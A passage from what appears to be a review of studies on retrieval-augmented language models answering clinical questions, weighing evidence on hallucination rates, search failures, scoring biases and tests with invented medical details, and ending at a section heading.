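The search had a recall@5 of 92%, and its misses cannot explain the whole gap. An average difference of 0.52 points across 50 questions is 26 points in total. If the missing 8% of passages belonged to four questions, those four could account for at most 16 points, because each answer can lose at most four. In that case, DeepSeek lost at least 10 points on questions where the search found the right passage. The other passages in the prompt may have distracted it, or a chunk of about 400 tokens may have held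 only part of the necessary information. Vollmer and colleagues also conclude that the remaining errors came from both the search and the model.

### The surgeons' ratings

In autumn 2025, in a round before this paired experiment, three surgeons rated 900 answers from six systems. Four were the open-weight models without the guideline. The fifth was a custom version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-5, with the guideline uploaded, and the sixth was a GPT-5 chatbot that searched the scientific literature. The surgeons gave the custom ChatGPT the highest accuracy score, 3.80, while the four base models scored 2.54 to 2.86. But they marked 7.3% of its answers as containing a hallucination, compared with 1.3% of Mistral Small's.

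Several things may have contributed to this. The round did not include GPT-5 on its own, so it could not separate the effect of the guideline from that of the model. An invented citation counted as a hallucination, and the custom ChatGPT cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, compared with 9.3% for Mistral Small, so it had far more chances to get a citation wrong. The surgeons also seem to have used the hallucination label sparingly. They gave Mistral Small's answers an average accuracy of 2.63, between "mostly incorrect" and "partially correct", but marked only two of 150 as hallucinations. The automated judge later flagged 36% of the same model's answers.

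For the paired experiment, the surgeons rated answers from which software had removed all citations. The researchers then asked them to guess whether each answer came from a model with the guideline. The surgeons were right 98.5% of the time, so the blinding had failed. Length alone may have revealed which model wrote many of the answers, since those with retrieval averaged 264 words and those without averaged 484. The surgeons' standards had also shifted between rounds. They gave the custom ChatGPT 4.78 for accuracy, up from 3.80. Vollmer and colleagues think this increase is consistent with raters expecting retrieval to help.

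Two measures, recall@5 and how often citations matched the retrieved passages, come directly from the retrieval logs, so the surgeons' expectations cannot have affected them. The citation match rate rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. Neither measure shows that the advice improved, although Vollmer and colleagues treat them as their strongest evidence. Recall@5 measures only the search, and a model that receives no passages cannot cite one, so its 0% was inevitable.

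The evidence for fewer false statements therefore rests mainly on the judge's hallucination flags. Nobody told the judge which answers came with the guideline, but it may have been able to tell, as the surgeons could. Its scores correlated closely with theirs (0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it may have shared their bias, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 106 and 10 hallucinations. If the true numbers were equal, the judge must have misclassified nearly 100 of 500 answers in the guideline's favour, despite having the reference answer each time.

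The judge's accuracy scores are easier to sway because automated judges tend to favour confident, elaborate writing. The researchers use these scores and the surgeons' very similar average gain of 0.61 points only as supporting evidence.

Shorter answers also contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If the error rate per word had stayed the same and errors were independent, cutting answers from 484 words to 264 would have lowered the hallucination rate from 42% to about 26%. The actual rate was 4%, so brevity explains only part of the fall. The reduction also remained large after the team adjusted statistically for length.

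### Neurology questions, with documents and with web search

*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025) covered more guidelines and used human raters. The researchers wrote ten questions for each of 13 guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. Half the questions tested knowledge and half described a hypothetical case. Each model answered all 130 questions four times.

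Two doctors rated every answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which model had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. "Wrong" covered answers that were incorrect, highly incomplete or potentially dangerous. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.915. OpenAI's GPT-4o performed best of the seven base models, so the researchers tested it again with the guidelines.

| GPT-4o's answers | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
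|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 87% |
| Inaccurate | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong | 12% | 4% |
| At least one fabricated source | 42% | 14% |

The guidelines also made the model more consistent. The ratings of its answers varied between repeats on 33 of the 130 questions without the guidelines and on 15 with them. The error counts are less informative than they look because the questions were repeated, so the 19 wrong answers out of 520 could have come from as few as five questions. The researchers don't report testing whether the raters could recognise answers written with the guidelines, and Vollmer and colleagues' experience suggests that they might have.

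About one answer in seven still contained a fabricated source, even though the model had real guidelines to cite. The systems with retrieval also made other errors, such as finding the right guideline but not mentioning that the recommended treatment was off-label (outside the drug's licensed use).

With the guidelines, GPT-4o answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 82% of the case questions. Masanneck and colleagues suspect that the search was less precise for cases because their wording was less like the guideline's. The search has to match a doctor's description of a patient to a guideline that names a condition and a treatment.

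A follow-up study, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), put the same questions to three versions of Perplexity, a commercial service that searches the web before answering. It compared searches of the open web with searches limited to the Academy's website and its journals' website.

| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites only |
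|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

Every version in this experiment searched for documents, so the experiment tested the choice of sources, not retrieval itself. In the basic version, the share of wrong answers started at 11.7% and fell by about a third. In the two stronger versions, that share hardly changed, and the improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct. The rise in correct answers from about 80% to 88% therefore overstates the benefit if the main concern is dangerous advice.

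OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature, answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. It searched a much broader collection than the restricted Perplexity searches, which covered the sites of the organisation that had published the guidelines in the test.

### Wrong answers caused by the search

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, asked four models 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck and one on acute stroke. All four models answered with retrieval, but only GPT-4o-mini also answered without it. With retrieval, its correct answers rose from 20.0% to 57.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. Two specialists, one of whom had helped write the questions, rated the answers without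 knowing which model had written them.

The improvement was large, but the result was still poor because the model got 13 of the 85 questions wrong. The best model with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 70.6% right and 10.6% wrong.

One of the researchers then traced the cause of all 50 wrong answers the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 cases (80%), the search had failed to supply the needed information. Some passages confused two treatments for a narrowed artery, surgery to clear it and a stent to hold it open. Other information was in tables that became unreadable when software converted the guideline to text. In eight cases, the passages were adequate but the model misread them or added information they didn't contain, for instance by getting the age limits wrong for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain. In the other two cases, the question was badly worded.

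Kim and colleagues, by contrast, attributed most hallucinations to faulty reasoning, but their models were given many of the facts, while Vach and colleagues' models depended on a search to find them. The 80% is also less reliable than a count of 40 suggests, because all four models received the same passages for each question, so one failed search could produce four wrong answers.

On 384 questions that a language model wrote from individual chunks, the embedding model used for search in the main experiment put the right chunk in its top five 74.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for simple keyword search. Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models may not handle specialised medical words well. In the NICE system, however, the best embedding model reached 96.2% on the same measure and keyword search reached 80.6%. A search method that works well on one set of guidelines may not be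 the best for another, so a hospital would have to test it on its own documents.

### Near-perfect scores for faithfulness and hallucination

The NICE experiment found an even larger difference. Lewis and colleagues asked five models their 70 questions with and without NICE passages. Faithfulness ranged from 34.8% to 59.6% without the passages and from 98.3% to 99.5% with them. OpenAI's o4-mini went from the lowest score to the highest.

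On this measure, a base model loses marks for any claim that goes beyond the source text, even a true one, so o4-mini's score of 34.8% does not mean that 65% of its claims were false. The models with retrieval also received a longer prompt with stricter instructions, which may have helped them stay close to the source. The automated judge was GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models in the test. These problems are unlikely to account for a rise of 65 percentage points, but they make the rise a poor estimate of how much false advice the system prevented.

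The experiment gives strong evidence that retrieval kept answers close to NICE's text, but it cannot show how much safer retrieval made them. The seven clinicians reviewed only answers written with retrieval, so nobody measured how many unsafe answers the same models would have given without the guidelines.

*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) directly compared dangerous errors. Contrast media are substances that make blood vessels and organs easier to see on a scan, and some patients react badly to them. The team wrote 100 fictional cases and tested Llama 3.2 11B on them with and without retrieval from a collection of guideline-based documents. The model is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the answers without retrieval and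 in none of those with it.

One case involved a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. Without the documents, the model recommended a total of 5–10 mL of contrast medium. With them, it calculated the dose from the child's weight and recommended 22.5–30 mL. In another case, involving a patient with an overactive thyroid, the model mentioned the risk of a thyroid crisis only when it had the documents.

A result of zero in 100 is compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 3%. Wada and colleagues use "zero hallucinations" to mean no clinically dangerous misinformation, so the answers may still have contained harmless errors. Only one radiologist assessed the answers in the main experiment.

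Three larger commercial models also had no hallucinations in these cases, even without access to the documents. The researchers suspect that the controlled, fictional cases were too easy to reveal such errors. On average, the radiologist also ranked all three models' answers above those of Llama with retrieval. The documents did make the small model considerably better, which matters to a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company. But the experiment provides no evidence that adding the same documents to a stronger model would reduce hallucinations.

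### A case where guidelines hardly helped

Some heart patients take antibiotics before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening infection of the heart's lining or valves. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 28 true-or-false questions about the American Heart Association's 2021 recommendations, giving the models passages from that document. They compared the results for three of the models with those from an earlier study in which the same three had answered without the document.

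Retrieval left GPT-4o's accuracy unchanged at 78.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it. When the researchers began the prompt with "You are an experienced dentist," retrieval raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini and lowered only Claude's. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study gives little evidence that retrieval either helps or harms accuracy on these questions.

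The test was also weak, because each question was worth 3.6 percentage points and the earlier results came from a different period, so the companies may have updated the models in between. The scoring may have penalised caution, because an answer that expressed uncertainty or declined to choose counted as incorrect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with the guideline, worse than guessing. It might have declined to answer when the passages did not settle the question, but the published accuracy figures are not enough to confirm this, and the study had no score for that model without retrieval.

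Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. The recommendations are well known, so large models have probably learned them in training. The document also presents its most important information in tables, which can make that information hard to retrieve. Vach and colleagues also saw tables cause errors.

The first explanation fits other evidence. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite an ophthalmology study in which retrieval greatly improved Baichuan, a medium-sized model, but only to about the level that GPT-4o reached without retrieval. They also cite Vishwanath and colleagues, who found that passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, changed models' accuracy by −10.3% to +1.9%. If a model can already answer a question correctly, the passages can add little and may make its answer worse.

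A model's size is only a rough guide to what it knows. DeepSeek is by far the largest of the four open-weight models that Vollmer and colleagues tested, and it gained as much as the smallest on the 25 added questions. Masanneck and colleagues found that GPT-4o without documents tended to do worse on newer guidelines. Retrieval would therefore probably help a hospital most with recent, local or obscure recommendations, even with a strong model.

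In a published reply, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out that overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors lead to undertreatment or overtreatment. If a dentist is wrongly advised that a patient with an artificial heart valve needs no antibiotics, the patient could develop a fatal infection. Wrongly recommending antibiotics for a low-risk patient is usually much less harmful. Two models could both score 80% even if one mostly made undertreatment errors and the other mostly made overtreatment errors. Mourão and Juliasse ask researchers to report the two types of error separately for each level of cardiac risk.

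### The pooled estimate of 1.35

Several of these papers cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright of studies comparing RAG systems with baseline models on clinical tasks. Each study contributed one odds ratio for the overall effect of retrieval, and the weighted average was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues describe the result as an improvement "by a factor of 1.35", which is easy to misread because 1.35 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of about 2.03, which corresponds to 67% correct. If the factor applied to accuracy instead, the model would go from 60% to 81%.

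The pooled odds ratio of 1.35 is much smaller than those in the guideline experiments. Masanneck and colleagues' results give an odds ratio of about 4.3 for GPT-4o, and Vach and colleagues' results give about 5.4 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference is probably partly because the meta-analysis combined studies that covered various clinical tasks and measured success in different ways. It also included a study in which clinicians compared Almanac's answers with those of standard chatbots, so some of the comparisons may not have used the same model with and without retrieval. The pooled result suggests that retrieval helps on average, but it is not a good prediction of how much a particular guideline system will improve a particular model.

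### Questions written from the guideline

The guideline experiments may also show larger effects because of how researchers wrote the questions. Vollmer, Masanneck, Vach, Lewis and Rewthamrongsris all wrote questions from guidelines, then gave the models those same guidelines. This guarantees that the right passage is in the collection, which a doctor with a real question cannot count on.

Suppose that the collection contains the answer to a share *f* of doctors' questions. If the system gets a share *a* of those right and a share *b* of the others, its overall accuracy is

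$$\text{accuracy}=f\,a+(1-f)\,b$$

The experiments set *f* to 1 and measure only *a*, so they give no estimate of *f* or *b*. GPT-4o with the neurology guidelines had an *a* of 87%. If the guidelines covered 70% of a neurologist's questions and *b* equalled the model's accuracy without documents (60%), its overall accuracy would be about 79%. If irrelevant passages lowered *b* to 40%, overall accuracy would be about 73%.

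Declining to give advice might be the safest response when the collection has nothing relevant, and the NICE system's prompt includes an instruction to do so. However, the search found all the relevant passages for all 70 test questions, so the test could not measure whether the model would follow that instruction.

Most of the collections were also small. Vollmer and colleagues' search covered one guideline at a time, and Vach and colleagues' covered two. A search of a single guideline on oral cancer cannot mistakenly return a recommendation for a different cancer, so the NICE system, with 300 guidelines, was a harder test in this respect.

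The answer key usually comes from the guideline too. An answer that repeated the four conditions for thrombolysis would count as correct, and a bleeding ulcer would matter only if the question writer had included one. Such a test measures the useful skill of finding and reporting what a guideline recommends, but it leaves out much of the work of applying the recommendation to a patient.

These limits affect how much retrieval helps more than whether it helps. When the collection contained the needed passage and the model did not already know its content, retrieval usually improved the answers, often by a lot. Real searches often don't meet those conditions, and in one expert review, covered in the next section, retrieval made answers worse.

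## Expert reviews of each step from search to answer

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Hyunjae Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts inspect every step of a RAG system, from the passages it found to the statements it wrote. (Yubin Kim, who studied medical hallucinations, is a different researcher.) Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. In December 2026 the team published a revision that corrects some figures and adds newer models, and the numbers below come from it unless stated otherwise.

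The researchers took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. For the retrieval system, the team surveyed 35 published studies of medical RAG and chose a design common among them. The system searched with the question exactly as written, used a single embedding model, MedCPT, and put the 16 best matches in the prompt.

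It searched 23.9 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia, along with textbooks and reference articles. It also searched 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, which made up only about 1% of the collection.

### What the experts scored

The scoring relies on a list of must-have statements for each question, the single facts an adequate answer has to include. Doctors had already written these lists for the patient questions. For the examination questions, GPT-4o extracted the statements from expert-written explanations. A medical student repeated this task for seven questions and agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of the statements (kappa 0.554).

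A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement. This test is strict because a passage that supported only a true but optional detail counted as irrelevant.

| Step | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Precision@16 | Share of the 16 passages that are relevant |
| Retrieval | Miss@16 | Share of questions for which none of the 16 is relevant |
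| Retrieval | Coverage@16 | Share of must-have statements that at least one of the 16 supports |
| Selection | Precision | Share of the passages cited in the answer that are relevant |
| Selection | Recall | Share of the relevant passages that the answer cites |
| Answer | Factuality | Share of statements that are factual, or share of answers in which all are |
| Answer | Completeness | Share of must-have statements included, with half marks for partial ones, or share of answers that include them all |

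Nine medical students judged retrieval and selection, and nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers. Each resident or fellow saw all four answers to a question in random order, without the reference lists and without being told which answers used retrieval. Some may have guessed, as the surgeons in Vollmer and colleagues' study did, but guessing would more likely have favoured retrieval, which did worse here. A bigger weakness is that the doctors agreed only moderately on what was factual (Krippendorff's alpha 0.512).

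### Losses between the search and the answer

On average, 21.8% of the 16 passages, or about three and a half, were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none was relevant, so the remaining questions averaged about five relevant passages each. Together, the passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements (33% in the 2025 version of the paper), so the search did not give the model most of the essential facts.

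The models then made poor use of the passages retrieved for them. According to the 2025 version, only 41–43% of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant, and they cited only 27–49% of the relevant passages available. GPT-4o cited a larger share of the relevant passages than Llama did. The passages GPT-4o cited supported 30.6% of the must-have statements, compared with 22.1% for Llama.

A model can also state facts that it learned in training, so the answers were not as incomplete as these figures might suggest. Still, retrieval lowered the share of answers with no false statements by up to 6.0 percentage points and the share of must-have statements included by up to 5.3 points. The 6-point drop is 12 answers out of 200, and chance could account for part of it. The review is stronger evidence that this common design failed to help than that it did harm.

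### How an irrelevant passage gets into an answer

One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, and the search returned some passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character. The system always passed along 16 passages, however poor the matches were. Llama then included some of the material about the character in its answer.

A reader would probably notice that mistake, but others are harder to catch. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study of how the body processes the drug. The study used a 400 mg dose but did not examine which dose was safest.

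Ranking passages by similarity to the question also causes the search to miss some relevant ones. To tell two diseases apart, a doctor may need to know about a test or symptom that the question doesn't mention. The passage that describes it may share little wording with the question, so it ranks below passages that repeat the patient's complaints.

Kim and colleagues linked each of these failures to a different kind of error. Statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often factual. Models also omitted must-have facts more often when the search had not found a supporting passage or the answer had not cited one. The same model had included some of these facts when it answered without retrieval, so the passages seem to have displaced knowledge it already had.

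The link between irrelevant citations and false statements is less certain, because a difficult question could cause both a poor search and a wrong answer. A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since it may have produced the sentence from its training and then attached the closest available source.

### Filtering the passages and rewriting the question

The team then tested two established fixes. The first was a filter that removes passages it classifies as irrelevant before they reach the main model. The researchers built it by training a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' 3,200 judgements of whether a passage was relevant to a question.

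The second repair changes the search query. The model first answers the question without documents and explains its reasoning, and the system searches with that explanation. If the explanation mentions the test that distinguishes two diseases, the search can now find passages about that test. The model then writes a new answer from the original question and the retrieved passages.

The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions that the team had not used to develop the repairs.

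| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
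| Average | 53.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 58.7% | 60.5% |

The largest total gain, 12 points on MedMCQA, came mostly from plain retrieval, and the repairs added only 2.8 points. On MedQA, plain retrieval lowered the model's score by 3.6 points, but adding the repairs produced a gain of 6.8 points instead. The larger Llama-3.1-70B gained less, 2.6 points on average with both repairs, and it lost 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

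*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also supports rewriting. It compared 40 configurations on MedQA with a collection of textbooks, and the best one combined embedding search with rewriting and reranking. That configuration scored 60.49%, less than Llama-3.1-8B scored without any documents in Kim and colleagues' sample, so the models in this study probably had more to gain.

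All these gains are on multiple-choice examination questions. The revision adds two tests that are closer to practice, though neither involves giving treatment advice from a guideline. On 1,278 published cases from the journal *JAMA*, also in multiple-choice form, plain retrieval left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy almost unchanged, and both repairs together raised it by 5.0 points. In the other test, the model produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each of 2,019 real dermatology records. The share of records where its first choice matched a documented diagnosis rose by 8.2 points with plain retrieval and by 10.5 points with the repairs.

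Experts also reviewed Llama's answers to 45 of the *JAMA* cases to check whether the repairs worked as intended. The share of cited passages that were relevant rose from 49.0% to 63.7%, so more than a third were still irrelevant. Factuality was 88.8% without retrieval, 87.4% with plain retrieval and 91.1% with the repairs. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance.

When the model rewrites a query, the system searches for the model's first idea, which may be wrong. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis.

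Dermatologists also reviewed 40 of the dermatology records without knowing which method had produced each list of diagnoses. At least one appropriate diagnosis appeared in the top three for 85.0% of cases with the repairs, 75.0% with plain retrieval and 72.5% without documents. However, each method missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

### The same test with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024. The revision tests nine models, listed here from least to most accurate without retrieval, on the same five sets of examination questions.

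| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

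Plain retrieval raised the scores of the three older models, though GPT-4o's only slightly, and lowered those of all six newer ones. Some of the drops are tiny, but GPT-5.4's loss of 2.6 points is too large to be due to chance, and it lost 5.0 points on the *JAMA* cases. The repairs recovered most of both losses but produced no gain. If a hospital upgraded its model without changing the search, retrieval that had helped the old model could therefore make the new one's answers worse. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with and without retrieval whenever the model, search method, collection or intended use changes.

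These scores measure only accuracy. The experts reviewed each step only for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no comparable count of the false statements and omissions that retrieval causes in newer models.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, although their models were no newer. They tested five open-weight models on ten sets of questions, with four search methods and four collections. They report that retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points, but some models lost more on multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection.

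The size of those losses is doubtful because some of the scores without retrieval look too high. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA in this study but 52.8% in Kim and colleagues' study, a difference far too large to result from sampling different questions. For open-ended questions, the team measured how much an answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether the answer was true.

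### Why searching a single guideline gave such different results

Vollmer and colleagues' judge flagged hallucinations in 42% of answers without the oral cancer guideline and 4% with it. The two experiments differed in nearly every part of their design.

| | Vollmer and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | One 156-page guideline | About 55 million articles and passages |
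| Source of the questions | The guideline | Patients and examination practice |
| Search | Keywords and embeddings, then reranking | Embeddings only |
| Passages in the prompt | 5 | 16 |
| Success of the search | 92% of needed passages found | 40.7% of must-have statements supported |

With so many differences, the two studies cannot show which one mattered. Other experiments have varied some of these features separately.

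The best-supported explanation is how closely the documents match the question, which mattered more than the documents' authority in a direct test by *MedFact* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 checked Chinese medical texts for errors, using the same search method with different reference documents. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.605 without documents, 0.622 with authoritative journals and guidelines, and 0.682 with documents from the same sources as the test material.

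Differences between question sets also suggest that search helps more when the collection covers the questions' source material. In Li and Zhu's experiments, GPT-4o searched the same combined collection for every set. Its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 78.3% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts that the collection covered, but fell from 93.1% to 92.5% on medical examination questions from MMLU. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise saw their largest gain when models searched PubMed to answer questions that experts had based on PubMed papers.

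A match is also easier to find when the question names the condition. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, researchers at Google had Gemini models choose up to five documents by title from 354 articles in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right article for 97.3% of treatment cases, in which the condition was usually known or suspected, but for only 56.1% of diagnosis cases, which asked what the patient might have. A question written from an oral cancer guideline is like a treatment case, while many patient questions and diagnostic puzzles are like the diagnosis cases.

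The same experiment suggests that strong models can still benefit from documents, despite GPT-5.4's losses. An automated judge rated 83.1% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans as following the recommendations when the model had no documents, and 96.2% when the researchers gave it the right excerpt. The cases and the scoring criteria both came from the articles, which favours retrieval, as in the guideline experiments.

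Kim and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that strong models gained nothing in their tests because the models had already learned the information in the collection. Google's results support this explanation. Web search raised the Gemini models' scores by an average of only 0.8 points in the main set of cases, compared with 4.6 points in cases where the recommendations had recently changed. It also raised scores by 4.2 points when cases called for international practice, but not at all when they called for American practice, which the models had learned better. Vollmer and colleagues' questions about recommendation grades in a German guideline probably also tested information that models had not learned.

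Irrelevant passages can lower accuracy, at least with older models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which every search method had found relevant passages. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 41% without passages to 66% with those found by keyword search. When the team mixed in 20 unrelated documents, it fell to 26%, which is worse than random guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe". Qwen2.5-72B scored 38% without passages and 35% with them, even before the team added unrelated documents. In Kim and colleagues' review, an average of 12 or 13 of the 16 passages were irrelevant, but the team didn't test the same questions with only those passages removed.

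The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. Replacing MedCPT with a newer general-purpose model did not consistently improve Kim and colleagues' results. Li and Zhu found little difference between embedding models, though keyword search alone did worse. Vollmer and colleagues' search also had a reranker, which might have removed many irrelevant passages from the larger collection. Neither study measured how much the reranker contributed.

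The evidence that the size of the collection caused the losses is weak. Li and Zhu found that GPT-3.5 did about as well with PubMed and Wikipedia combined as with medical documents alone. With both repairs in place, Kim and colleagues got their most consistent gains from the full collection, and accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell when they searched only Wikipedia or only medical reference works. However, these experiments compared very large collections with one another. They did not keep the questions fixed and expand the search from one guideline to millions of documents, so it is still conjecture that a smaller collection would have prevented the losses.

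Differences in scoring may also explain part of the contrast. Vollmer and colleagues based their answer key on the guideline, whereas the doctors in Kim and colleagues' study compared answers with an expert's answer and general medical knowledge, much of which GPT-4o had already learned. Retrieval had fewer errors to correct in that study, but it could still introduce new ones.

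## Tests with false questions and faulty documents

In the experiments described so far, researchers asked sensible questions and waited for errors to appear. They can also deliberately put a fault into the question or the documents and check whether the system detects it. This lets them study a rare problem without running thousands of ordinary cases.

### Invented diseases and laboratory tests

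In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave six models 300 short cases written by doctors, each containing one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt or did not mention the detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to about 83%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

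Every case contained a fault, so a model that flagged every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly, even if it also flagged rare tests that exist. The reduction from 66% to 44% therefore doesn't show whether the warning made models better at distinguishing false terms from real ones or just more likely to flag any unfamiliar term.

Warnings also helped in a more recent experiment with 20 models. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that brief reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The experiment used prepared clinical instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about invented details.

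False details can come from the patient's record as well as from the person asking. Omar's team took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. One of these was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary advice, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan (2026, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models released in 2024 and 2025, without retrieval. Forty-five questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones, and the other 55 had no faults and served as a comparison. Errors that could change treatment appeared in 60 of 225 answers to the faulty questions (26.7%) and in 5 of 275 answers to the others (1.8%).

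Much of this contrast comes from the scoring, as Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge. In 57 of the 60 answers, the model described an invented protocol or concept as if it were real, and the scoring rule for this error applied only to the 45 faulty questions. Wrong numbers and outdated claims were scored on every question, and they appeared in 5 of 225 answers to the faulty questions (2.2%) and 5 of 275 answers to the others (1.8%). The models often accepted an invented premise, but there is little sign that doing so made the rest of their answers less accurate.

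### False assumptions in patients' questions

None of these tests used retrieval, though Omar's team planned to try it, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Retrieval has trouble with things that do not exist. A search for "serum neurostatin" would still return its highest-ranked passages, perhaps about real blood tests. Keyword search would give the invented word a score of zero in every chunk, which is a useful clue, but the model usually receives the chunks without their scores.

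*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval using false assumptions that patients had made themselves. Its 1,103 questions came from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and in each case the doctor had corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In one example modelled on these questions, a woman who takes insulin for diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red toe, which needs urgent examination.

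The team tested models on 100 of the questions and measured whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it went along with one. An answer could do both. For example, GPT-5 told the woman not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it safely.

| Model | Measure | No retrieval | With retrieval | Given a list of the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
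| GPT-5 | Corrected an assumption | 88% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Went along with one | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Corrected an assumption | 78% | 69% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Went along with one | 60% | 49% | 33% |

With retrieval, both models corrected fewer false assumptions, but they also accepted fewer. Three open-weight models showed the same pattern. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 was also the judge, although it agreed with two physicians on 93% of a sample of labels.

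The last column suggests that documents help so little here because GPT-5 often answers the patient's question as asked, despite having the information needed to correct it. When the prompt listed the false assumptions, 60% of its answers still went along with them.

### Findings copied from another patient's report

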